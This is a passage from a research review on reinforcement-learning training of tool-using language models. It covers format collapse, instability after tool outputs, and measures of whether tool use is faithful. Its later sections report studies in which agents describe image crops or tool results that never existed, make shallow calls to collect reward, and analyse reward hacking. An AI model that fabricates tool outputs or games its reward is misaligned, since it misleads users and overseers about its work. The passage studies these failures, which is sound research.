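Hao and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to a mismatch in the prompt. Qwen3 normally writes a block of reasoning before it acts, and developers turn this off by inserting an empty reasoning block. The team inserted an empty block before every action during RL but not in the fine-tuning examples, so the model was sampling in a format it hadn't been fine-tuned on. Training curves with and without the block support this explanation, but it can't be complete, because RL also ruined the 1.7B model without prior fine-tuning, when there was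 no such mismatch. The team also removed the empty block when computing the updates, so training adjusted the probability of each action in a slightly different context from the one in which the model had produced it. That could have destabilised both runs.

A larger model also lost its tool-call format after a cold start. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about long videos by requesting several clips at once. About 30% of the 97,000 training examples contained tool calls. The model wrote well-formed calls when the software always picked the most probable token. Under the random sampling that RL uses, only 47.4% of rollouts contained a valid call before RL began, and only 18.2% did after nine GRPO steps. The model often wrapped its calls in a tag meant for Python-style code instead of the tag from its fine-tuning.

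Tool abandonment explains part of that fall, since a rollout that makes no call also counts as lacking a valid one. But the share of rollouts with a properly closed reasoning block also fell, from 51.8% to 26.8%, which abandonment wouldn't cause. The later figures come from only 56 rollouts, equivalent to eight attempts at each of seven questions, and the team didn't repeat the run with other random seeds.

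When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on the Python-style tag, it reverted to its original tag in 5.4% of rollouts during RL and used the newly taught one in only 1.8%. Fine-tuning seems to have made one format the most likely choice without removing the other, which random sampling then brought back.

The same team also blocked the updates on structural tokens, so that RL trained only the content between them. After 11 steps, the format reward had still fallen from 0.13 to 0.11, which suggests that direct reinforcement of control tokens is not the whole cause. Updates to ordinary text can still change the probability of a tag through the shared weights.

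A reward for closing tags did help. A rollout gained 0.4 for a closed reasoning block and 0.3 for completing the whole sequence of blocks, and lost 0.3 for a reasoning block left open. The team halved these amounts before adding them to the rest of the reward. They also fixed the opening tag of every response and varied the number of video frames the model saw before calling a tool. By step 19, 52.6% of rollouts contained a valid call. Test accuracy improved much less, by 0.1 to 2.9 points over ordinary GRPO on six tests, probably because the model always chose the most probable token during testing, which avoided much of the problem.

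### Supervision during reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues tested two ways of adding supervision to the RL updates. In the first, they replaced one of the eight rollouts for each question with the correct solution. If the other seven fail, the correct solution has a normalised advantage of about +2.65 and each failed rollout has one of about −0.38. A group that would otherwise have given no learning signal now pushes the model strongly towards text it might almost never write itself. In the second, they gave the model a hint about the solution while it generated two of the eight rollouts, and removed the hint before the update. This also trains the model on text it would probably not have produced without the hint.

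Neither method prevented collapse in either model. For the 1.5B model, KL divergence rose much higher than in ordinary RL. Hao and colleagues attribute this to text that the model hadn't sampled unaided. They also suspect the learning rate, because fine-tuning worked better at $10^{-5}$ than at the $10^{-6}$ they used for RL, and a method that combines fine-tuning and RL in one update has to use a single rate.

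Alternating supervised fine-tuning with RL worked much better. After a round of RL, the team collected the questions on which every rollout had failed, fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to them, and went back to RL. The RL rounds grew longer, from 50 to 100 to 150 steps for the 1.5B model. Each supervised round shows the model correctly closed tool calls again, so format errors have less time to build up. The 1.7B model got its best score, 23.25, with this method, whereas fine-tuning it only at the start had ended in collapse.

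The last method adds written reflections. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, reads each trajectory alongside the correct sequence of calls and explains what went wrong. In one example, a user asks the model to book a flight and then post a message about it. The model books the flight correctly but tries to post without logging in, then guesses the username and password. In its reflection, GPT-5-mini explains that the model should have asked the user for the login details, and lists the correct calls to make after receiving them. The model then trains on these reflections together with the solutions to failed questions.

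Reflections raised the 1.5B model's score from 20 to 25.75 but lowered the 1.7B model's from 23.25 to 19.5. They also add extra examples of correct calls and the judgement of a much stronger model, so the 1.5B model's gain may not come from the reflective form. The evidence for reflections is weaker than the evidence for interleaving because the two models' results conflict and the paper gives only one score for each method.

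### The same models in an unfamiliar format

Hao and colleagues then tested the 1.5B versions on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, whose tools and scenarios the models had not seen before. They ran it once in Qwen's own call format, which the models had used in training, and once in ACEBench's format, which was new to the models.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | ACEBench in Qwen's format | ACEBench in its own format |
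|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| Fine-tuning on BFCL | 24.1 | 0.00 |
| RL alone | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Fine-tuning on BFCL, then RL | 6.5 | 0.00 |
| RL with expert rollouts | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| RL with hints | 0.0 | 22.50 |
| Interleaved fine-tuning on failed questions | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, plus reflections | 25.8 | 12.00 |

The third row is the main reason Hao and colleagues believe the model keeps its tool-calling skill when its format breaks. The model that collapsed under RL scores zero in the format it trained on, but it scores almost as well as the untrained model in ACEBench's format. If RL had destroyed its ability to choose a function and fill in the arguments, changing the tags would not have restored it.

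This is good evidence that the model kept the simple skills it started with. It doesn't show that RL taught the model anything that the collapse then hid, because the model scores slightly lower than before training. It also isn't evidence about multi-step tool use, the purpose of the training, because every version, including the untrained one, scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn questions in the unfamiliar format. The test covers only one small model.

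The table also shows that supervised training on one call format protected that format during RL but left the models much worse at using another. In ACEBench's format, the two interleaved versions score 8.75 and 12, less than half the untrained model's 26, and ordinary fine-tuning lowers the score to zero. No version beats the untrained model on ACEBench in either format, so the gains on BFCL-V3 didn't carry over to new tools.

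### Improbable text after tool outputs

Collapse can also begin with tool output. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using RL without a cold start. Training was smooth when the model could write only one program per problem, but when it could write several and read the results in between, the gradients (the proposed weight changes) repeatedly spiked in size and performance fell.

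Masking excludes tool outputs from the loss, but they remain in the context. An error message or a column of numbers may be unlike anything the model would write, and the text that follows it becomes less predictable. In one trajectory that Xue and colleagues examined, the model gave high probabilities to its own tokens in the first turn. Runs of low-probability tokens appeared in the second and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense. Each of these runs becomes part of the context for later text, so the effect accumulates.

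Improbable tokens matter because they allow very large updates. Xue and colleagues show that the gradient at a token, measured at the network's final layer of scores, has a size proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, $A$ is the advantage, $P(c)$ is the probability of the token the model wrote, and the sum runs over every token it could have written. If the written token had a probability of 0.99, the square root is about 0.01. If the written token had a probability of 0.001 and some other token had 0.99, the square root is about 1.4, or about 140 times as large.

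The ratio can make this much worse because GRPO's clipping doesn't cap it when the advantage is negative. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can't have a ratio above 2, but one that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100. An improbable token in a failed rollout can therefore dominate an update.

Xue and colleagues' remedy is to leave a whole trajectory out of the weight update if it contains a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Void turns are rare in successful trajectories and common in broken ones. According to a later version of *SimpleTIR*, an excluded trajectory's reward still counts towards the group average, so excluding it doesn't change the other rollouts' advantages.

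| Treatment of broken trajectories | 2024 AIME | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Block updates on the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Block updates on tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but still train on the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out trajectories with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The harm seems to come from training on these trajectories, since stopping the model at the void turn (fourth row) helped only a little. GRPO still penalises sensible calls early in a trajectory that goes wrong later, even when individual tokens are blocked.

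Hao and colleagues' empty call would count as a void turn, so the filter might have slowed the collapse in their training, though nobody has tested this. The filter would first need a new definition of a void turn, because in BFCL-V3 a turn with no call can be correct, such as when the model asks the user for a password. Once every rollout had collapsed, the filter would leave nothing to train on.

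Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar build-up. It tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log ratio between the trained model's probability for each token and a reference model's. This figure stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool outputs, while the usual training metrics (loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence) all looked stable.

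An average can hide a tail of large ratios. If nine tokens in ten have a ratio of 1 and the tenth has a ratio of 10, the average log-ratio is only 0.23, but the 95th percentile is 2.3. The average squared ratio, which governs how noisy the updates are, is about 11, compared with 1 if every token had a ratio of 1. When Microsoft restricted what the tools could return, the tail stopped growing, which supports unfamiliar outputs as the cause of the growth. The post describes these experiments as small and reports trends without exact effects, so it is better evidence for what to monitor than for how often runs fail this way.

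### How correct calls lose probability

Search agents can break down in the same way by another route. Search-R1 learned to search without a cold start, but Deng, Li and colleagues found that GRPO training in this style collapsed within 300 steps for all four models they tried (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, 2025). The published GRPO scores for Search-R1 come from the best checkpoint before collapse.

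In one run, the probability the model assigned to correct rollouts began to fall around step 60, even though the reward was still rising. After about step 120, this probability fell sharply and the gradients exploded. The share of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so monitoring only the format of the calls would have given no warning.

Failed rollouts increasingly contained the same good searches as correct ones. By step 140, about 60% of failed rollouts opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as the opening search of a correct rollout. GRPO penalised these searches when the final answer was wrong, even though it reinforced them in correct rollouts. As the searches became less probable, the penalties caused larger and less predictable changes to the model. Eventually the model wrote random tokens in place of its opening search.

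Deng and colleagues added a penalty for updates that make an action less probable overall in a rollout that succeeded or had an advantage of zero. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose probability fell. Without it, the 3B instruction-tuned model collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 training was still stable at step 500. Average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1%, and for the 7B base model from 35.0% to 48.0%.

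A competing explanation has little to do with tools. Many training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute the updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this mismatch after a run with multi-turn tool use failed, and in *When Speed Kills Stability* they attribute sudden collapses to it. Deng and colleagues object that the mismatch doesn't explain why PPO stays comparatively stable on the same search tasks. But their own penalty would counter a fall in the probability of good actions whatever the cause, so its success doesn't rule out the mismatch.

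## What counts as unfaithful tool use, and how common it is

Unlike format collapse, unfaithful tool use has no single agreed meaning. Papers use the term for several different faults, and four questions tell them apart:

1. *Execution.* Did the environment run the call that the model made, or claims to have made?
2. *Evidence.* Does the tool output contain what the question asks about?
3. *Dependence.* Would the model have continued differently if the output had been different?
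4. *Need.* Would the model have been less likely to answer correctly without the call?

Tool use is faithful when the call ran, its output contains the evidence, and what the model does next depends on that output. The call does not have to be necessary. If a model enlarges a collar it could already see and reads the colour from the crop, it uses the tool faithfully but wastes some computation.

The log of a run settles execution, and a person or a judge model can check evidence by looking at the output. Dependence and need are harder to establish because they concern runs that didn't happen. To test dependence, an experimenter can replace the output and let the model continue. For need, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, compare two probabilities of a right answer:

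$$\text{need}=\Pr(\hat y=y^*\mid\text{execute})-\Pr(\hat y=y^*\mid\text{skip}).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's final answer and $y^*$ is the correct one. A recorded run contains only one of the two branches, so the log alone isn't enough to compute the difference. The difference can be negative when a misleading tool output turns a right answer into a wrong one. In that case, the model depended on the tool but would have done better without it.

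### Four awkward cases

The question about the dog's collar shows how these properties come apart.

| What happened | Executed | Evidence in output | Dependence | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop shows pavement, answer right | Yes | No | Unknown | Probably not |
| Crop shows the collar, model ignores it | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Model describes a crop it never made | No | None | None | Unknown |
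| Model settles on "red", then crops the collar | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Probably not |

When a crop shows only pavement, one model might write that the dog is not there, go back to the full picture and answer correctly. Another might write that the crop shows a red collar and also answer correctly. Only the second model has made something up, but a check that only tests whether the dog is in the crop fails both.

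An ignored crop, by contrast, looks correct on any inspection of the image, so only an experiment that changes the crop can reveal that the model ignored it.

A reader of the final answer may not notice that a tool call never ran, although a log would show it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of traces reported tool results when no call had run. Much of this happened because the surrounding program accepted the final answer without executing the call if a model wrote both in one go. The rates therefore depend on the set-up as well as the model, and most of the models were old by 2026. Three annotators and an automatic validator disagreed on 18 traces. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result that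 most of the annotators accepted.

The late call resembles the interaction collapse described in *ASTER*, where a model solves a problem in text and then runs a trivial program to check its answer. The check may still be useful, because the model might have revised its answer if the program had disagreed. An output that agrees with the answer can't show whether the model would have done so, so testing whether the answer depends on the tool requires an output that disagrees.

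### Looking inside the crops

Hou and colleagues checked whether the model's crops contained evidence relevant to the question. They showed GPT-4o the question and each crop, one at a time, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object or content the question mentioned. GPT-4o did not see the model's reasoning or code. An attempt counted as faithful if at least one crop passed.

They tested four agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B: DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner, Thyme and their own CodeV. Pixel-Reasoner is another model trained to crop, while Thyme and CodeV write code to manipulate images. In the table, "right with relevant crop" is a share of all questions. The fourth column is that share divided by accuracy.

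| Model | V\* accuracy | V\* right with relevant crop | Share of right V\* answers | HRBench-8K accuracy | HRBench-8K right with relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 59 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 43 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 80 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

The paper gives its figures both as a share of correct answers (57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner, in its opening comparison) and as a share of all questions (49.7% and 34.1%, in its full results). The two sets are consistent apart from a small difference for DeepEyes. The share of all questions goes up when a model becomes more accurate, even if its crops are no better. The share of correct answers avoids this problem, but it can go up when a model starts to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly without a good crop.

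Although DeepEyes and CodeV have the same accuracy on V\*, CodeV both answered correctly and produced a relevant crop on 68.0% of all questions, 18 percentage points more than DeepEyes.

Thyme's 7.0% has a different explanation. Hou and colleagues read its rollouts and found that fewer than 10% called a visual tool. The model often reasoned in text about a "cropped image" that it had never made. If that rate holds on V\*, most of its few crops were on target, and its evidence score was low because it rarely made a crop at all.

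Even this rate differs between papers evaluating the same model. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that Thyme averaged 1.0 tool calls per question on V\* and that CodeV averaged 3.2 on HRBench-4K. Hou and colleagues, however, say that CodeV made three or more calls on at most 1% of questions. The papers don't resolve these differences, which may come from prompts or image settings, so a faithfulness score from one set-up may not hold in another.

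On HRBench-8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly but had a relevant crop for only 13.3%, so it answered 58% of all questions correctly without one. Those answers were not necessarily all guesses, because the untrained model scores 63.6% with no tool, using only the full image, the answer options and luck. Hou and colleagues attribute the low rate of relevant crops to the difficulty of finding small regions in very large images. GPT-4o may also have failed to recognise tiny objects in crops that did contain them.

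### What the crop score leaves out

The rule that one relevant crop is enough favours models that crop often. If a random crop has a 20% chance of showing the object, a model that crops at random passes 20% of the time with one crop and 49% of the time with three ($1-0.8^3$).

The judge's instructions are also lenient. If the question is whether the dog stands to the left of the fountain, a crop of the fountain alone passes, even though it can't answer the question. If the question is about the dog's collar, a crop of the dog with its neck hidden passes. The instructions also set no limit on size, so a crop of half the photograph could pass if the dog is clear enough.

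CodeV also had an advantage over the other models because it was trained on nearly the same criterion that GPT-4o applied in the evaluation. Its RL reward included a judge model's verdict on each tool output, and the judge was instructed to favour any crop that clearly contained a relevant object, without requiring all of them. The training judge was a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and was stricter about large crops. CodeV's lead shows that the reward improved what it directly measured, but is weaker evidence that CodeV uses tools better in other ways.

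Wang, Xing and colleagues removed part of this doubt by scoring the same agents with another judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, and a prompt different from the one in their own training. CodeV again came first among the older agents, so its lead doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences. Their own model scored 1.6 to 41 points higher than CodeV, depending on the benchmark, in a version that kept the images it had judged unhelpful. But they had also trained it on a reward for helpful images, so its lead is open to the same objection as CodeV's.

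Their scores are not comparable with those in the table either, because they cover only correct attempts that contained at least one tool-made image. If a model answered ten questions correctly, skipping the tool on nine and cropping well on the tenth, it would score 100% by this count but 10% as a share of all correct answers.

### Changing what the tool returns

A relevant crop doesn't show that the model looked at it. Hou and colleagues therefore interfered with the tool outputs on V\*. While the model worked on a question, they masked every returned image, replaced it with noise, replaced it with a crop from elsewhere in the picture, or removed it. They then counted how often the model's reasoning, later tool actions and final answer changed. With the images masked, the percentages were:

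| Model | Reasoning changed | Actions changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 39.7 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| DeepEyes | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| CodeV | 85.9 | 48.9 | 9.6 |

The other three changes gave a similar ordering for reasoning and actions. When the crop came from the wrong part of the picture, CodeV's reasoning changed in 82.7% of cases and DeepEyes' reasoning changed in 5.2%.

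When its crop came back blank, DeepEyes carried on as before in nearly every case and never tried a different crop. CodeV changed its next actions almost half the time, for instance by cropping again. This is the best evidence that CodeV uses what its tool returns, and it is more independent than the crop score because nobody trained CodeV on altered images. The size of the gap between the models is less certain. A reworded sentence and a new plan may both count as changed reasoning, so a model that normally comments on its crops at length has more text that can change.

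The models differ much less clearly in their final answers. V\* has 191 questions, so CodeV's 9.6% is about 18 changed answers and DeepEyes's 5.2% is about 10. The test counts changed answers without checking whether they got worse.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model can still see the original photograph. The model may have decided on "red" before it cropped, so the crop had no effect on the answer. It may have noticed that the crop was blank and sensibly found the collar in the full picture. Hou and colleagues report that CodeV often did something like this, switching to reasoning in text or answering directly. Or the crop and the full picture may both have shown a red collar, so either one was enough to support the answer.

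The untrained model answers 75.0% of V\* questions correctly without tools, and CodeV answers 84.8% correctly with them. If CodeV's crops explained the whole difference, removing them should change roughly one answer in ten, which is close to the observed 9.6%. But RL also improves how well a model sees without tools, since the run without a cold start reached 78.5% while hardly using its tool. The 9.6% is therefore compatible with CodeV relying on its crops when they matter, but it doesn't establish that CodeV does so.

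Other studies found that intermediate images have little effect on answers. According to Wang, Xing and colleagues, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) corrupted the images that models produced while reasoning and found that their predictions barely changed. They also cite work in which models scored about the same without the intermediate images and paid more attention to the original image.

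A contradictory tool output is a more revealing test than a blank one, and Liu and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3-VL-30B. They chose photographs containing a known object and inserted a false detector report that the object was absent. The model's probability of saying that it could see the object was 0.993 after a true report and 0.142 after the false one. Telling the model to distrust reports that conflicted with the picture raised the second figure only to 0.461. The model had the photograph throughout, so access to the original image doesn't guarantee that a model will resist false tool output. However, the report was a sentence rather than a crop, and a flat statement that something is absent may influence the model more than a blurry enlargement.

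### Whether the call helped

Liu and colleagues also measured how often tool calls improve an answer. They ran Qwen3-VL-30B on five visual benchmarks with six tools, including text recognition, object detection and cropping. They made the model commit to an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls.

| Effect of the call on the forced answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right (helpful) | 11.8% |
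| Right to wrong (harmful) | 9.9% |
| No change in correctness | 78.3% |

Helpful calls outnumbered harmful ones by about 300 out of nearly 16,000.

The forced answer misses some of the ways a tool call can help. A crop that raises the model's confidence in "red" from 55% to 99% counts as no change, as does a detection that only helps two steps later, when the model crops the detected region. Final accuracy provides another check. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to block calls that looked unlikely to help, which cut the average from 2.73 calls per question to 1.02. Average accuracy held up, so many of the blocked calls were unnecessary.

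Some of the harm came from faulty tools. A sample of calls included 309 cases where the model had the right answer before the call and the tool output was wrong. In 43 of them (13.9%), the model switched to a wrong answer. This rate is approximate, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on about a third of the sample.

In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use tools only for questions that need them. Each model first answered every question five times without tools. A question was "text-easy" for that model if at least four answers were right and "text-hard" if at most one was. They dropped the questions in between, then had each model answer the rest five more times with tools optional.

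*Mode Adaptiveness* is the average of two rates: how often the model uses a tool on text-hard questions, and how often it refrains on text-easy ones. A model that always uses its tools scores 50%, and so does one that never does. *Tool Effect* compares a gain with a harm:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x\in\text{hard}}\sum_{i=1}^{5}u_{x,i}\,c_{x,i},\qquad \text{harm}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x\in\text{easy}}\sum_{i=1}^{5}u_{x,i}\,(1-c_{x,i}).$$

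$N$ is the number of questions, $u_{x,i}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ at question $x$ used a tool, and $c_{x,i}$ is 1 if the attempt was right. The gain is the share of all attempts that used a tool and got a text-hard question right, and the harm is the share that used a tool and got a text-easy question wrong. The results below are averages over five benchmarks of perception, mathematics and puzzles. The last column is accuracy with tools available minus accuracy without them.

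| Model | Tool use, text-hard | Tool use, text-easy | Mode Adaptiveness | Gain | Harm | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 4.3 | 7.1 | 48.6 | 0.19 | 0.12 | +0.73 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 50.2 | 7.85 | 6.11 | +0.83 |
| CodeV | 14.8 | 22.5 | 46.2 | 1.26 | 1.19 | +0.31 |
| Metis | 32.6 | 27.3 | 52.7 | 1.14 | 1.10 | −0.54 |
| Beacon | 94.8 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 9.29 | 6.16 | +1.96 |

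CodeV used its tools less on hard questions than on easy ones, and having them added only 0.3 points to its accuracy, even though it had the best crops in Hou and colleagues' comparison. That comparison used different benchmarks, however. Only one of the five here requires searching for small details, and Hou and colleagues had deliberately avoided rewarding tool use on tasks that don't call for such a search. DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes, by contrast used a tool almost every time, and its errors on easy questions cancelled most of its gains on hard ones.

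The gain overstates what the tools contribute. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time from text alone. The question has about a 53% chance of counting as text-hard, because that is the chance of at most one success in five attempts. If the model then tries again with a tool that returns only blank images, it will still be right 30% of the time, and each of those successes will count as a gain. Chance inflates the harm in the same way. The change in overall accuracy avoids this problem, and by that measure even Beacon, the best of the five, gained about two points from its tools.

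### Search, code and other text tools

When a fact appears only in a tool's output, a model has to use that output to report it, whereas a model that crops a photograph can still see the whole image. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) applies this to 750 questions in fields such as medicine and law. For each one, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. If the answer contains the remembered value, the model either skipped the tool or ignored its output. Another 250 questions come with the same tools but don't require them.

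The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly on 86.3% of the questions that required it. Most failures were skipped calls, which occurred on 12% to 29% of these questions, depending on the model. Seventeen models ignored a returned value on fewer than 6% of these questions. The other two were Llama-3.1 models, and the smaller one ignored the result on 30% and also called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none. Ignoring a result therefore seems rarer here than missing the target is among visual agents, but the task is much easier because the model only has to report the one short value that the tool returns.

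Following a tool against one's own memory counts as success in Soni's test, but much the same behaviour counts as failure in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Yang, Song and colleagues corrupted the results of web search, a code executor and a second language model, and tested 14 models. On average the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. In some traces a model questioned the result or even stated the correct answer, but still adopted the corrupted one. A high rate of dependence can therefore mean good use of evidence or credulity, depending on whether the tool was right.

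*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) proposes a control in which the same agent goes through the same steps but receives no evidence about the task. Bad tool outputs will nearly always lower accuracy compared with good ones. Comparing bad outputs with no evidence shows whether the agent would have done better by ignoring its tool, as some agents would have when the feedback was persistently misleading.

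*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents trained with RL on the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning after each search used the retrieved text. Search-R1 passed 68.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. In a check on 100 examples, one of the researchers agreed with an earlier Claude model's labels 85% of the time.

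A second version of Search-R1, trained with an added format reward, passed only 24.1% of the time on Natural Questions, yet it answered slightly more questions correctly (48.8% against 48.0%). It often wrote its next query without discussing the retrieved documents. It probably still used them, because the baselines without a search engine got at most 32% right. Like Hou and colleagues' changes in reasoning, this measure depends on what the model writes down. A model can use a document without mentioning it, or summarise one faithfully and then answer from memory.

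These scores also don't show whether the documents support the answer. An agent can summarise a page accurately, cite it and give a correct answer that isn't on the page. This is a failure of evidence, like the pavement crop but with text, and catching it requires comparing the answer with the cited page. Gurram's validator does something similar for simulated tools. It recomputes what the tools should have returned, which isn't possible on the open web, and accepts an answer only if every value in it can be traced to those results.

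When a tool's output is long, the model may not see the evidence it contains. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that run a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports can be as long as 846,800 characters. Agents received either the whole report or a table of contents from which they chose lines to read. They computed the correct value about as often in both conditions, but answered with it less often when they had to look it up. Checking only that the report contains the correct value would pass even the runs where the agent didn't answer with it, so an audit also has to record which parts of the output the model opened.

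Running code can make a model's answer depend more strongly on its intermediate steps. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested eight models on four datasets and measured how far their answers departed from the intermediate steps that were supposed to determine them. On one dataset, the gap reached 0.63 when the models had to work out the consequences in text. When a tool did that computation, the gap fell to 0.03 or less for every model on that dataset, and below 0.03 in most of the other cases. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness was therefore difficulty in carrying out the steps. The result is less encouraging for the tools discussed above, because a model has to do little more than copy an answer computed by a program, while it still has to interpret a crop or a web page.

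## Whether reinforcement learning causes unfaithful tool use

Hou and colleagues suspect that reward hacking explains the irrelevant crops they found: the model learns to collect the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Written out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. An outcome-only reward gives a correct rollout the same score whether or not its tool use was faithful.
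2. The cold-start model produces both kinds of rollout.
3. So RL moves the model towards the unfaithful kind.

The first step is true by definition, and the second is very likely. The third doesn't follow from them, because giving two behaviours the same reward doesn't train the model to replace one with the other. For RL to make tool use less faithful, something else has to favour the unfaithful rollouts.

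### What an indifferent reward does

In the idealised dynamics from *PRIOR*, each update multiplies the probability of every correct rollout by the same factor. If faithful correct rollouts are twice as common as unfaithful correct ones before RL, they are still twice as common afterwards.

The algebra that gave the tool initiation rate also works for faithfulness. Let $\phi$ be the share of tool-using rollouts that are faithful, and let $c_f$ and $c_u$ be the accuracy of the faithful and unfaithful ones. Then

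$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=\phi(1-\phi)(c_f-c_u).$$

Suppose a model crops an image in each of 100 attempts at a question. The crop shows the evidence in 60 attempts, and 45 of those end in a right answer. The crop misses the evidence in the other 40, and 20 of those end in a right answer. If training eventually removes the 35 wrong attempts, the share with a good crop rises from 60% to 69% (45 of 65). Among correct answers alone, the share is 69% throughout. Under these assumptions, outcome-only RL should raise a faithfulness score measured over all attempts and leave one measured over correct answers unchanged, provided that good crops lead to right answers more often than bad ones do.

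Ordinary gradient ascent is not quite so neutral. Suppose the model chooses between three kinds of attempt (faithful and right, unfaithful and right, wrong) using one adjustable score for each. If the two right kinds have probabilities $p_f$ and $p_u$ and the overall accuracy is $A$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_u}{p_f}=(1-A)(p_u-p_f).$$

Among responses that reach the right answer, RL increases the share of whichever kind of tool use is already more common, faithful or unfaithful. *Echo Chamber* reports a similar effect with answer formats, where one format crowded out the rest. RL could therefore amplify unfaithful tool use, but only if it was already more common than faithful tool use.

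### What could favour unfaithful rollouts

Hou and colleagues most directly name invocation bonuses as a cause, blaming them for unnecessary image operations and trivial computations. Suppose that out of 100 correct rollouts, 10 use the tool faithfully, 10 use it unfaithfully and 80 answer directly. If a bonus eliminates the direct answers and the two kinds of tool use stay equally common, unfaithful tool use rises from a tenth of all rollouts to half, although half of the tool-using rollouts are still faithful, as before.

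*CodeV* doesn't test this by training the same model with and without a bonus. The closest experiment is the *ASTER* run that required a tool call for any reward, which often ended in shallow checks. That model had no cold start, so the result shows that a model can meet such a requirement with shallow checks, but not that RL made good tool use worse.

Pressure to be brief could also favour careless calls. Some recipes penalise long answers, and a limit on tokens or calls has a similar effect when it cuts a rollout short. The available evidence doesn't show this happening. During *CodeV*'s final run, responses got shorter and tool calls fewer, but the judge's score for tool outputs, which was part of the reward, went up. In *PRIOR*, where the reward depended only on the answer, reasoning before the first call got longer during RL, including for the model trained on the filtered LF25 demonstrations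 (from 312 to 377 tokens).

Unfaithful rollouts might also be right more often, making $c_f-c_u$ negative, if tool outputs mislead the model and it does better by ignoring them. Ma and colleagues found that RL on a zoom tool mainly reduced the harm the tool did, and they describe the result as a conservative policy. A model can reduce this harm by cropping better or by giving its crops less weight. The second change would make it more accurate but less faithful, because it would depend less on its tool. DeepEyes seems to give its crops little weight, since it behaved almost the same when they were blank. But Hou and colleagues ran that test only on finished models, so DeepEyes may have ignored its crops from the start.

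### What finished models leave open

The same problem affects all of *CodeV*'s faithfulness scores. Its ablation tables give accuracy for the cold-start checkpoint and the model trained on accuracy alone, but the tables and appendices give no faithfulness score for either. The only curve that tracks the quality of tool outputs during training comes from the run that rewarded that quality. Scoring both checkpoints for faithfulness on the 191 questions in V\* would take little work and would test the claim directly.

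In the accuracy-only run, the model drifted towards text-only reasoning. This failure is tool abandonment rather than unfaithful tool use, and a model that rarely calls its tool has few chances to crop the wrong region.

DeepEyes can't show a drift away from good demonstrations, because it wasn't trained on any. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an example of eliciting tool use through end-to-end RL. Many of its correct answers came without a relevant crop, but this may have been even more common before RL.

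Thyme is a more useful case because Hou and colleagues fine-tuned *CodeV* on 333,000 examples selected from Thyme's supervised data, following Thyme's settings, and then used a different RL stage. CodeV called its tool once or twice on most questions, while Thyme seldom called its tool and often described crops it had never made. Since the two models had similar cold starts, this difference suggests that the RL stage matters a great deal.

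One possible explanation is that Thyme's RL removed the tool calls but left the language around them, so the model kept describing crops it no longer made. Mentioning a "cropped image" doesn't make an answer wrong, so the reward would do little to discourage it. Confirming this explanation would require Thyme's rate of imaginary crops before RL, which *CodeV* doesn't report. The two projects also used different RL questions, and Thyme's reward was not based purely on outcomes because it included a consistency term.

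### Before and after RL in *PRIOR*

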